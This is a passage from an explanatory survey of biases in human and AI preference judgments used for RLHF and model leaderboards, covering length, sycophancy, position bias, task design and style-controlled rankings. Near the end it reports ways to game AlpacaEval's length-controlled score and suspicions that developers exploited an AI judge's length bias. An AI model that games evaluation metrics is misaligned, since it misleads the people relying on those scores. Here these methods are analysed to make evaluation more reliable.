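Length bias and sycophancy would be harder for this method to handle than anchoring or the Linda puzzle. In the simulated data, each label was either sound or biased, but a real annotator who picks a long answer may have been influenced by both its content and its length. Suppose the long answer is better and wins 70 votes out of 100, but the judge flags those votes as possible length bias and gives them a β of 0.3. Their weights add up to 21, compared with 30 for the short answer, so the worse answer wins because of how the judge treats length. As earlier sections described, AI judges often favor longer and more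 sycophantic answers themselves, so a judge might instead give a high β to choices that these biases influenced.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. They respond that they allow it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defense is much weaker for length or formatting, which people may have good reasons to value.

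A related approach estimates the probability that each recorded choice is the reverse of what the person intended. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), predict this probability from features that include the two answers' average length and the difference between their lengths. If the estimate exceeds 50%, the choice becomes evidence for the rejected answer, which no positive β allows. But someone still has to know when to trust the estimate, because different reversal rates can fit the same votes equally well. If a long answer wins 60% of the time, people meant to choose it 75% of the time if 30% of choices are reversed, but only 25% of the time if 70% are reversed.

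The length features also stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so the estimated probability of reversal does not depend on whether the person chose the longer one. A reversal probability below 50% makes choices noisier when lengths differ but does not favor the longer answer.

### Modeling the bias itself

The alternative is to estimate how much appeal the bias adds and subtract it. In the earlier length example, the short answer was better by 0.5, but length added 0.8 to the long one's appeal, so the long answer won 57.4% of the time at β = 1. Suppose researchers also have pairs of answers known to be equally good, and the longer one wins 69% of the time. The log-odds of 69% are 0.8, which is the appeal that length adds. The log-odds of 57.4% are 0.3, and subtracting 0.8 leaves −0.5, which correctly puts the short answer ahead by 0.5 even though most annotators chose the long one.

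The correction works only because the equally good pairs supply the outside standard that votes lack.

In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, assuming that a biased person was merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the person's behavior and relying on prior beliefs about the reward. Even an approximate model of the bias often helped a great deal. Modeling the right type of bias at the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming noise, and so did modeling one kind of shortsightedness as another. In the length example, a developer who estimated the bonus at 0.6 instead of 0.8 would still rank the short answer first, but one who estimated it at 0.2 would not.

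A known bias can make behavior more informative. In a driving simulation, cars that planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, which revealed about one bit of information about their goals. Cars that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they valued, and revealed almost nothing. Comparisons can work similarly. If a perfectly consistent annotator adds a known bonus of 0.8 to the longer answer and still picks the shorter one, the shorter answer must be better by more than 0.8. The same choice by an unbiased annotator would show only that the shorter answer was better.

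Learning the bias from data would avoid having to guess its type. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with 12 simulated people moving through grid worlds, some rational and some shortsighted, overconfident or otherwise biased. A neural network learned how each person planned, then inferred what they wanted. The table shows how much of the possible reward a program earned by acting on these inferences, averaged over the 12 people:

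| Assumption about how people plan | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than either standard assumption, but only with some outside information or a starting assumption that people are nearly rational. Without either, it failed almost completely, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect.

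The neural network was also an imprecise planner. When people made no random errors, a program with an exact planner did better than the learned versions, even though it wrongly assumed that biased people planned perfectly. With a perfectly rational person, the program with the exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the version trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning from data should be combined with what is known about human biases. Imprecise planning matters less for pairwise comparisons, where a length bonus can be a single number.

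Some biases are more complex. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues address context effects, in which people's evaluation of an option depends on how they contrast it with the others. They note that cognitive scientists have models of these effects, but that the models have been too hard to compute for use in preference learning. Confident wording is also hard to correct for, because it can hide errors. Correcting for it as a fixed bonus would penalize confidence equally in right and wrong answers.

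The table compares the three approaches for the biases covered so far.

| Bias | Single β | Varying β | Explicit bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No. The pull always favors the longer text, so lowering β cannot correct the order. | Sometimes. Sound votes must carry more total weight than biased ones. | Yes, if other evidence shows how much of length's appeal is unearned. |
| Position | Mostly, if the order is random, because the pull averages out within each pair. | Somewhat better, since position matters more in close pairs. It still has no direction. | Yes, if the software records the order and varies it. |
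| Confident wording | No. Firm wrong answers can keep winning. | Partly. It can give more weight to claims that annotators could check. | Partly. A fixed bonus covers a liking for the tone, but missed errors need a term that depends on accuracy. |
| Sycophancy | No. The pull follows what the user believes. | Sometimes, if the judge knows the facts and enough annotators chose the correction. | Yes, if the developer can identify false beliefs and the answers that endorse them. |
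| Fatigue | Roughly, for random clicks. No, for shortcuts such as picking the longer answer. | Yes, for random clicks, if records or repeated items reveal them. Shortcuts can look reliable. | Needed for shortcuts, with a pull that grows during a session. |

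## Changing the judging task

Weights and bias terms correct choices that annotators have already made. A developer can also change the task by altering what annotators see, which answers they can give or what help they get. A better task design can lead an annotator to notice an error, which no later correction can do.

### Random order and repeated pairs

The cheapest change is to randomize which answer appears first, so that position bias acts mostly as noise, and to record the order.

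Randomizing the order of the answers is enough to measure a bias toward one side, because both sides then get equally good answers on average. But detecting a small bias takes many judgments. If annotators pick one side 53% of the time, a developer needs about 2,200 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level.

A swap test requires an extra judgment per pair. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the test on every pair with an AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped.

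If the position bonus is a fixed amount, dropping the flipped pairs removes its effect exactly. In the earlier example, one answer is better by 0.5 and the left side adds a bonus of 2. The better answer wins in both orders 16.9% of the time and loses in both 6.2% of the time. The log-odds between these outcomes are 1.0, which is twice the reward gap, whatever the size of the bonus. However, this method needs two judgments for every pair, and in this example it drops 77% of the pairs. For human annotators with a small position bias, randomizing the order and repeating a few pairs is more efficient.

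### Letting annotators decline to choose

A "can't tell" button is meant to give annotators an alternative to clicking at random or using a shortcut. In the earlier fatigue example, the short answer's win rate fell from 62.2% to 49.8% when a fifth of judgments followed the rule "pick the longer one". If the tired annotators had pressed "can't tell" instead, and the developer had excluded those judgments, the win rate would have stayed at 62.2%.

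An "unsure" button works only if annotators know that they are unsure. Someone who has missed an error in a confident answer has no reason to press it. The button may also tempt people to skip comparisons they could have judged with more effort.

Annotators do use such options. Bansal and colleagues found that people chose "equal" 30.9% of the time in a set of 500 comparisons. The researchers dropped ties before training their reward models, which makes the remaining preferences look stronger. Suppose 40 annotators prefer answer A, 29 prefer B and 31 call it a tie. The fitted reward gap at β = 1 is 0.32 without the ties, but 0.22 if each tie counts as half a vote for each answer.

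"Equal" and "can't tell" mean different things. "Equal" is evidence that the reward gap is close to zero, while "can't tell" may only show that the annotator doesn't know the subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had no tie option but let annotators say that neither response was valid, and the researchers removed any pair for which even one annotator said so. If one button covered "equal", "can't tell" and "neither is valid", the data wouldn't show which one the annotator meant.

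### Ratings, rankings and separate scores

A developer can also ask annotators to score each answer on its own. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, direct comparisons of the same answers, then checked whether the two formats put the same answer ahead:

| Result of the two formats | Share of 500 human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same answer ahead, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
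| A tie in only one format | 45.0% |
| Opposite answers ahead | 14.2% |

Much of this inconsistency, which Bansal and colleagues describe as serious, may be ordinary disagreement between annotators. When they compared one annotator's direct comparisons with the majority choice of three others, agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between ratings and comparisons was almost the same, at 63.1%. Both figures give half credit when only one side called a tie.

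Their second experiment is better evidence that the format matters. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and had each pick the best of 64 answers to 553 prompts. When people compared the picks with an older OpenAI model's answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's 39.2%, against 33.9% for answers picked at random. When people rated the answers instead, the two methods improved on random picking by about the same amount, 4.3 and 5 percentage points. A developer who used comparisons both to collect feedback and to test the results would have seen a clear advantage for comparison training that ratings did not confirm.

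Neither format showed a length bias in this study, in which answers had at most 128 tokens. Comparisons may produce more consistent judgments, at least for images, though annotators who agree more can still share a bias. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the aesthetics of 612 pairs of images. Their agreement was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for preferences inferred from ratings, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

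Scoring correctness and style separately is meant to reduce the influence of confident wording and length. It also lets the developer decide how much each quality counts, instead of leaving that to each annotator. Annotators have to answer at least one more question about each answer. But a separate question does not help them find errors. Wu and Aji's crowd workers still missed errors when asked about accuracy alone.

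### Instructions and session limits

Researchers can instruct annotators in writing not to reward length for its own sake. In the earlier length example, the short answer is better by 0.5, so an instruction that cut the length bonus from 0.8 to 0.3 would put the short answer ahead. An instruction that turned the bonus into a penalty of 0.3 would overcorrect, so a long answer that was better by 0.2 would lose.

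The size of the effect of such warnings is uncertain because Kapur and colleagues gave theirs to everyone in the experiment. An instruction can also strengthen a bias, as Wu and Aji's mention of "level of detail" probably did.

Eckman (2025), who studies survey methods, recommends writing labeling instructions at an eighth-grade reading level and testing them before use. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (FAccT, 2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it elicits people's judgments and combines them. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, because it determines what a model may say.

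D'Alonzo and colleagues concentrate on how developers select and instruct raters. They find current practice weak in several ways by the standards of survey research. For example, developers often fail to establish that a question measures the quality it is meant to measure. They also often fail to define whose opinions the raters are supposed to represent, a problem that better wording alone would not fix.

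*HelpSteer3-Preference* may show an unintended effect of annotator training. One contractor's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while those of another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often called one answer slightly better. The researchers suspect that the first contractor trained its annotators to state stronger preferences, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Since strength of preference can affect the training signal, a developer should know what contractors tell their annotators.

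Session limits address fatigue, but preparation takes up a larger share of a short session. If annotators need five minutes to reread the guidelines, that is 17% of a half-hour session and 4% of a two-hour one. Limiting an annotator's total work has a larger drawback, because people improve with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), raters without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool had more experience. Breaks preserve that experience, but frequently replacing annotators would lose it.

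### Teaching people to follow the formula

Most research on annotator models changes the formula to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried changing the judging task so that people's choices would fit the formula. Participants compared pairs of short routes through grid worlds rather than pieces of text. In the main grid world, a delivery vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules before comparing routes.

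The logistic formula needs a number for each route, and the researchers considered three:

- **Partial return** is the total of the points collected along the route.
- **Regret** is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones.
- **Change in expected return** is the points collected plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting one.

A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can score well on partial return but badly on regret. When moves have no random effects, regret and change in expected return rank routes the same way.

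The first intervention displayed the relevant number beside each path, which was possible only because the researchers knew the true rewards. Developers normally don't. The second trained people to calculate the number and use it, with practice and feedback. The third changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers instead asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgments based on partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgments based on regret.

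The table shows whether choices moved toward the intended number, and whether a program that learned rewards from those choices then acted well more often:

| Intervention | Intended number | People (treated, control) | Choices shifted | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
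| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new domain | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new domain | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, random effects | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
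| Question, random effects | Regret | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

People trained on the delivery task then judged the routes of a spaceship trying to reach Earth, a new domain with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second set of rules tired people out. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble focusing and following the rule than those trained in partial return. Training in regret also had less room to improve judgments, because the control group already chose largely according to regret.

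Rewording the question had one unintended effect, in a version of the delivery task where tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping they would judge by change in expected return, but the significant shift was toward regret. Developers would therefore need to test a new question rather than trust their intuition about it.

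Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the tests treated each person's many choices as separate observations, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The results also provide little evidence about length or sycophancy, because the researchers did not try to correct those biases. When annotators compare single answers to a prompt, the three numbers are largely the same. The differences between them would matter more for long conversations or for AI agents that take many steps.

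### Splitting answers into claims

Long answers are hard to compare because the reader has to remember the first while reading the second. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that addresses this by using GPT-4 to split both answers into claims that each state one fact. The interface fades the less relevant claims and draws links between similar ones, while keeping the full text available.

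In the main test, 160 people each judged ten pairs from HH-RLHF, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary screen. They matched the dataset's original label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). Excluding people who reported full certainty raised the improvement to 6.4 percentage points. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, which adds five hours per thousand comparisons.

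The original labels are a weak standard of accuracy because they are also human choices and may share the biases that a better interface should remove. All participants also judged pairs from the same set of ten, so the result might not hold for other prompts.

Shi and colleagues also simulated annotators at different values of β and found that splitting helped most when β was low. Part of that gain may come from the paper's formula, in which the simulated annotator adds up the scores of an answer's claims. Suppose two answers have eight claims each, and each claim scores 0.7 in one answer and 0.6 in the other. If each whole answer gets the same score as each of its claims, the gap is 0.1, and at β = 2 the better answer wins 55% of the time. Adding the claims' scores makes the gap 0.8 and the win rate 83%, as if β were eight times higher. A sum also favors whichever answer makes more claims,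 which could bring length bias back.

The experiment could not show whether real annotators have this problem, because the researchers removed pairs that differed by more than 30 words. The interface also does not suit judgments of tone or coherence, which depend on the whole text.

Splitting a question into parts can also leave out its main point. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions and tested AI help on 191 of those that GPT-5-mini was least sure about. The model broke each question into parts, and people answered the parts on which its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but it did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers think the parts covered the topic of a conversation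 rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The final test had only 122 questions, so the gains for individual subject areas are rough estimates.

### AI-written critiques and evidence

Critiques are meant to point out errors that annotators would otherwise miss, including those in confident or agreeable answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python then reviewed code. Some started with a critique already written by the model and could delete, edit or add comments.

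Contractors with this help wrote more complete reviews than those without it. The joint reviews were no more complete than the model's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs. A review took about 50 minutes, far longer than most developers could spend on a comparison.

The critic also worked on other kinds of task. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had called "flawless" and asked people to look again where it reported a problem. They lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The first figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest that critiques help direct attention to hidden errors.

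McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved judgments, and they warn that critics could remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones. What the assistant shows raters may therefore matter as much as its accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested this by having raters mark sentences from Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters.

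For these hard sentences, the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, using about 72 people per condition. The only form that significantly improved overall accuracy was showing the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
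| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below no help |

When people saw the full explanation, they followed the AI whether it was right or wrong. When they saw only quotations, they benefited from its research but still made their own judgment. Raters completed about 14 sentences an hour across the conditions.

Using the AI's verdict where it was confident, and the majority of raters with quotations elsewhere, gave 91.3% accuracy on all the sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided. But in the later round, with about 471 people per condition, the more practiced raters did no better with quotations, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

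The newer study by Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness. Showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on the questions it was least certain about from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. People improved mostly by adopting good suggestions rather than by catching bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the suggestions were correct, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong.

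### When help pulls people toward the assistant

When annotators comparing two answers defer to an AI judge that favors long ones, the effect is the same as that of the length rule in the fatigue example. Deferring in about a fifth of close cases can therefore be enough to make the worse answer win. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because they all see the same recommendation.

Agreement between annotators can make this problem look like an improvement. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos and labeled them normal or abnormal. In half of the 180 sessions, they started with labels suggested by an AI, which they could edit. The suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, and annotators agreed with one another more.

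People may have agreed more because they stopped disagreeing about trivial details, such as the exact second when an event began, or because they anchored on the AI's view. The variety of event labels changed only slightly, which favors the first explanation, but Gutiérrez and colleagues leave the second open. Judging text also differs from labeling videos, because the suggested judgment may be the whole answer.

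A developer could test for anchoring by giving different annotators opposite suggestions for the same pair. If their choices follow the suggestions, the preferences are coming from the assistant. Showing suggestions only after annotators make a first choice would also record what they thought unaided, but they would have to judge each pair twice.

### Whether a designed task manufactures preferences

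Someone could object that a developer who trains annotators, rewords the question and selects the evidence will get the preferences the developer wanted. The data would then look like public opinion but reflect company policy.

No version of the task is neutral, however. An ordinary screen that forces a choice and vaguely asks for the "better" answer also shapes the results, though less deliberately. Knowing the purpose of the task can also change people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgments because they believed an AI would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it a norm.

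Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer the objection by separating what people want from how they report it, and say they aim to change only the reporting. They can check this in a grid world, where they know the rewards and can see whether a program learns them better. Most text answers have no known reward, so a change in people's choices could be a clearer report of the same preference or a new preference.

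The distinction also assumes that people have a preference to report. A better task can help them express one, but if they have none, as with the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, the wording of the question may determine their answer.

The objection applies only weakly to random order or a "can't tell" button, because neither sets a standard for what annotators should value. Giving annotators evidence is usually defensible too, if the evidence is selected fairly. The objection is much stronger against an instruction to prefer concise answers, because it decides for annotators something they might have decided differently. A company may have good reasons to want concise answers, but the resulting judgments measure how well answers meet its standard rather than what people prefer. D'Alonzo and colleagues found that OpenAI's public documents do not contain enough information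 about RLHF for outsiders to assess decisions of this kind.

Developers can test how much judges' preferences depend on the wording of the task by giving similar groups of judges different instructions for the same pairs. If an answer wins under every reasonable version, the preference probably doesn't come from the wording. If the winner changes, someone has to decide which version measures the right thing, because collecting more comparisons under any of them won't settle that.

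## Estimating preferences at equal length and style

Regression adjustment uses votes already collected to estimate how people would have voted if both answers had been equally long and formatted alike. Its best-known use is in ranking language models, where it changes the ranking but not the votes or any reward model trained on them.

### Separating models from their style

The regression predicts each vote from which models competed and how their answers differed in style:

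log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two models. Each d is the difference between their answers in one measured feature, such as length or the number of lists, and each g is the weight of that feature. If style should not affect the judgment, the style terms estimate the bias gap. Researchers fit the strengths and weights together, as they fit ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. They then set every d to zero to get the estimated win rate at equal style, logistic(s(A) − s(B)).

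In an example with invented coefficients, a model called Brief has a strength 0.4 higher than a model called Long. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' word counts divided by their combined word count, and its weight is 1.2.

| Words from Long | Words from Brief | Length feature | Log-odds for Long | Long wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 57.9% |
| 300 | 200 | 0.2 | −0.16 | 46.0% |
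| 200 | 200 | 0 | −0.40 | 40.1% |

If 80% of prompts resemble the top row and 10% resemble each of the other rows, Long wins about 55% of the votes and ranks first. At equal length it would win 40.1%, so Brief ranks first after the adjustment. With only these two models, the regression can separate strength from length because the difference in length varies across prompts.

### Style control on Arena

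Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. It introduced style control in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS ran the site. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes a regression with four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so 20 extra tokens matter much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. It then normalized the features to make their weights comparable.

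| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had the largest effect. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is conventional, an answer one unit longer than one from an equally strong model wins 56% of the time, compared with only 51% for an answer with one unit more of lists.

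The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Answers with more lists are probably longer too, so a regression without length attributes both effects to lists. The weight for length could likewise include the effect of something nobody measured.

The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
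| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for formatting than from adjusting for length, so a feature's average weight is a poor guide to how much it matters for a particular model. On hard prompts, adjusting for style and length moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh.

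In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, added emoji and tone. An AI model labeled the tone of each model's responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports these weights, with length still far ahead:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
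| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |

Headers, lists and bold text also stayed in the regression, with weights between 0.014 and 0.029. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the new ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Some of that advantage may reflect quality. LMArena's example of a negative answer complains about the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask for abuse, for example with "Roast me". For those users, a harsh tone is part of a good answer, so an adjustment that removes the effect of tone also removes some of the quality.

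Sentiment control does not correct for sycophancy. The labeling instructions told the AI model to ignore the user's messages, so it could identify a cheerful answer but not one that endorsed a false belief.

The current leaderboard also corrects for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes on these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the organization whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. When Arena started counting these votes in May 2026, it added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The position term is easier to defend than the length term, since screen order is clearly irrelevant to an answer's quality.

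Arena's style adjustment varies between leaderboards. In August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Its ranking code and a fraction of the votes are public, so outsiders can check the calculation.

### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. People chat with a model of their choice, and the app sometimes shows them two replies side by side, one from that model and one from a rival. The app hides the models' names until the person chooses the left or right reply, "both good" or "both bad". A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The remaining 13% or so were presumably ties.

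Scale AI's regression includes length, formatting, and how long each reply took to load. It also allows for any advantage of the model already in the conversation. People tended to prefer replies that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load. Scale AI suspects that users take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but it acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. The effects on rank were large for some models:

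| Model | Original rank | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest replies and lost the most from the length adjustment. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, so it gained from the formatting adjustment.

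Adjusting for loading time is questionable when the delay comes from reasoning that improves the reply. Claude models with extended thinking beat their ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though not consistently overall. If users chose those replies because they were better, the adjusted scores understate the models' quality.

### Correcting an AI judge

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with fixed reference answers, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) adjusted the results for length. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length, with the effect of length levelling off when the difference is large. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be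 if the answers were equally long.

The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking predated style control, so it contained whatever length bias the voters had. The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favored length more than people did. It does not show that the adjusted scores are free of length bias, or that they match how people would vote if the answers were equally long.

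Dubois and colleagues also told models to be as concise, or as detailed, as possible. A score that ignores length should change little between the two instructions:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
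| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

The adjustment worked very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. But for the older GPT-4, the difference between the two instructions shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Perhaps the adjustment was too weak, or this model's detailed answers really were better.

The older GPT-4 also rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models trained on preferences fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that this would make sense if developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

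### When style carries substance

LMSYS acknowledges that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better. In the invented example, length adds 0.72 to Long's log-odds in the top row, and Brief is 0.4 stronger. If more than about 56% of that 0.72 reflects useful detail, Long deserves to win those comparisons. The regression doesn't estimate how much of the 0.72 reflects useful detail, so researchers need another way to decide whether length is a legitimate reason for a preference.

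Choosing the features also means judging what counts as style. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, ran a similar regression with nine features on three collections of human votes. One feature, the richness of the information, raised the odds of winning by 89% per unit in one collection and 68% in another. An estimate that sets differences in richness to zero would leave out much of what people reasonably want from an answer.

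No feature had a statistically significant effect in all three collections. Friendliness mattered in one and figurative language in another, while in the third, people slightly disliked an authoritative tone. Chevi and colleagues suggest that differences between users or unmeasured factors explain the variation. If users differ, a leaderboard that applies a single weight to all voters overcorrects for some and undercorrects for others. Any unmeasured feature that tends to accompany length also distorts the weight on length.

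Experiments can avoid some of this confounding. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, which would remove the correlation between a model's style and its other qualities.

### When a model never writes short answers

Suppose Long always writes 400 words and Brief always writes 100. The votes show only that Long wins 57.9% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.32. Brief could be stronger by 0.40 with a length weight of 1.2, or Long could be stronger by 0.32 with a length weight of zero. Both explanations fit the votes perfectly, and more votes of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

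Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which requires the data to include some cases at the values being compared. Arena estimates one length weight for all models, so it can use evidence from other models, but this assumes that the weight suits each one. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for every model, so its estimates depend more on how much that model's own answers vary in length.

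D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) came across a likely example in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They trained a small Llama 3 model to imitate a stronger model's answers, and its answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a test built from questions with known answers, the same training run raised its score by at most 2.5 points on one version and 5.1 on another.

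D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that positivity may fail, but they did not test whether it does. The two benchmarks also measure different things. Extra length does not reliably inflate the adjusted score either, since another of their models wrote 12,669 more characters on average and its score fell by 22.3 points. As a remedy, they suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when it doesn't produce enough of them by itself.

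### Tuning to the adjusted score

Researchers at Meta and New York University showed that length can still affect the adjusted score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), they trained a Llama 3 model to obey word limits, then changed only the limit in its instructions. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%. At the best setting, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium. A developer could therefore gain several points by finding the length that gives the highest adjusted score.

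Dubois and colleagues gamed the adjustment more deliberately by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did much better than the reference and were about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large length weights, which the published benchmark uses, reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

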